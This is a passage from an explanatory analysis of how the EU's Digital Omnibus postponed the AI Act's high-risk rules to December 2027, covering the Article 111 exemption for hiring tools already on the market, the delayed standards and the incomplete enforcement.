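| Commission proposal | Six months after a Commission decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | Those first sold before whichever date applies |
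| Adopted Omnibus | 2 December 2027 | Those first sold before 2 December 2027 |

Under the original Act, the company knows it has a little over eight months, but it has no standards to follow.

The Digital Omnibus proposal made the compliance deadline uncertain. Companies would have to comply in August 2026 if it failed, but if it passed, the deadline could fall at any time up to December 2027, with only six months' notice. The law firm William Fry advised clients to keep preparing, because nobody knew when the Commission would decide or whether the law would pass (*EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*, 2025). This was sensible, since a company that stopped work would save some money if the Omnibus passed but would be unprepared if it failed. Cautious companies therefore got little relief while the proposal was pending.

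The agreement of 7 May 2026 makes the new date very likely, but it came less than three months before the old one. A company that followed William Fry's advice has already done much of the work that the delay was supposed to spare it. It can use the sixteen extra months to adjust its compliance program once the standards appear.

France Digitale correctly warned that reopening the Act would create legal uncertainty. For eight months, companies had to plan for more than one deadline. Supporters of delay were also right that the standards would not be ready. The standards were still unfinished in September 2026, so keeping the August deadline would have forced companies to comply without them.

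Much of the uncertainty came from how the EU changed the dates. If the Commission had proposed the short separate law that Caroli described, and it had passed as quickly as she thought possible, the hiring company could have known its new deadline early in 2026. Legislators could then have argued about AI literacy and registration without putting the date in doubt.

The fixed date gives the company certainty about when it must comply, but less about what it must do. If the standards are late again, the company will face a deadline without them in December 2027. Some companies may also put off preparing in the hope of a second delay, since the EU has already postponed the rules once.

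### Tools already on the market

Article 111 exempts systems from the Act's high-risk rules if they were sold before those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus keeps this exemption but moves the cut-off date, so a hiring tool launched in the autumn of 2027 can now qualify, whereas it would have had to comply under the original dates.

The new law also states explicitly that the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. If the company lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the tool is intended for public authorities, such as a state employment service, the company must make it comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for tools intended for private employers. The Act's bans also apply to old systems.

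In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026), Soares quoted Caroli as saying that a hiring system launched before the new date might remain outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole". He said it encouraged companies to bring their riskier systems to market early, because those have the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, also expected companies to rush systems to market.

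The data protection bodies had objected to exempting existing systems as early as 2021, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The weakness was therefore already in the original Act, but the delay exempted another sixteen months of new products.

The effect of the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products often, and a company that retrains its hiring program on new data or adds automatic rejections may lose the exemption. A company that freezes its design to keep the exemption may fall behind competitors. Still, a simple ranking tool could stay in use for years without much redesign, and the applicants it ranks would not get the protections the Act was meant to give them. The exemption is a stronger objection to the Omnibus than the delay alone, because some of these systems may never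 have to comply.

### Standards and enforcement in late 2026

On 1 September 2026, Vera Lúcia Raposo wrote on Verfassungsblog that the Omnibus mostly delayed the rules and that new dates could not fix some of the problems. CEN and CENELEC were still working on standards meant to serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and she thought a standard that worked in one might mean little in another. Too few notified bodies, the outside organisations that check certain high-risk products, had the expertise to assess a product under several EU laws at once. She feared that companies would be just as uncertain after waiting sixteen months.

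The shortage of notified bodies mainly affects some providers of biometric systems and manufacturers of products such as medical devices. The maker of a hiring tool can assess its own product, so it is more exposed to the delay in the standards than to the shortage.

Supporters of the Omnibus can reasonably point to its preamble, where the European Parliament and Council state that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had put the effective application of the rules at risk and could have raised companies' costs considerably. More time addresses that problem, even if it leaves others unsolved. Besides changing deadlines, the law lets assessment bodies use a single application to qualify under several laws. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not become high-risk for that reason.

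A later start date changes which systems the Act covers in practice, because every hiring tool launched before that date can stay outside the Act. This weakens the European Commission's defence of its proposal. In the memorandum, the Commission expected no effect on fundamental rights because it was changing neither which systems the Act covered nor what they had to do.

Raposo's prediction depends on how quickly the standards arrive. The European AI Forum estimated that providers need them 12 months before the rules begin, which means by 2 December 2026. The standards were still unfinished in September, and the Commission must publish references to them once they are done, so companies will probably have less than 12 months. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after selling them, only three months before the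 rules for hiring tools begin.

Enforcement is also incomplete. National governments now have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, which were originally due a year earlier. The Commission's AI Office will supervise AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities will still supervise most other systems, such as a hiring tool that a small company builds on an unrelated company's model. The delay was partly caused by these authorities being set up late.
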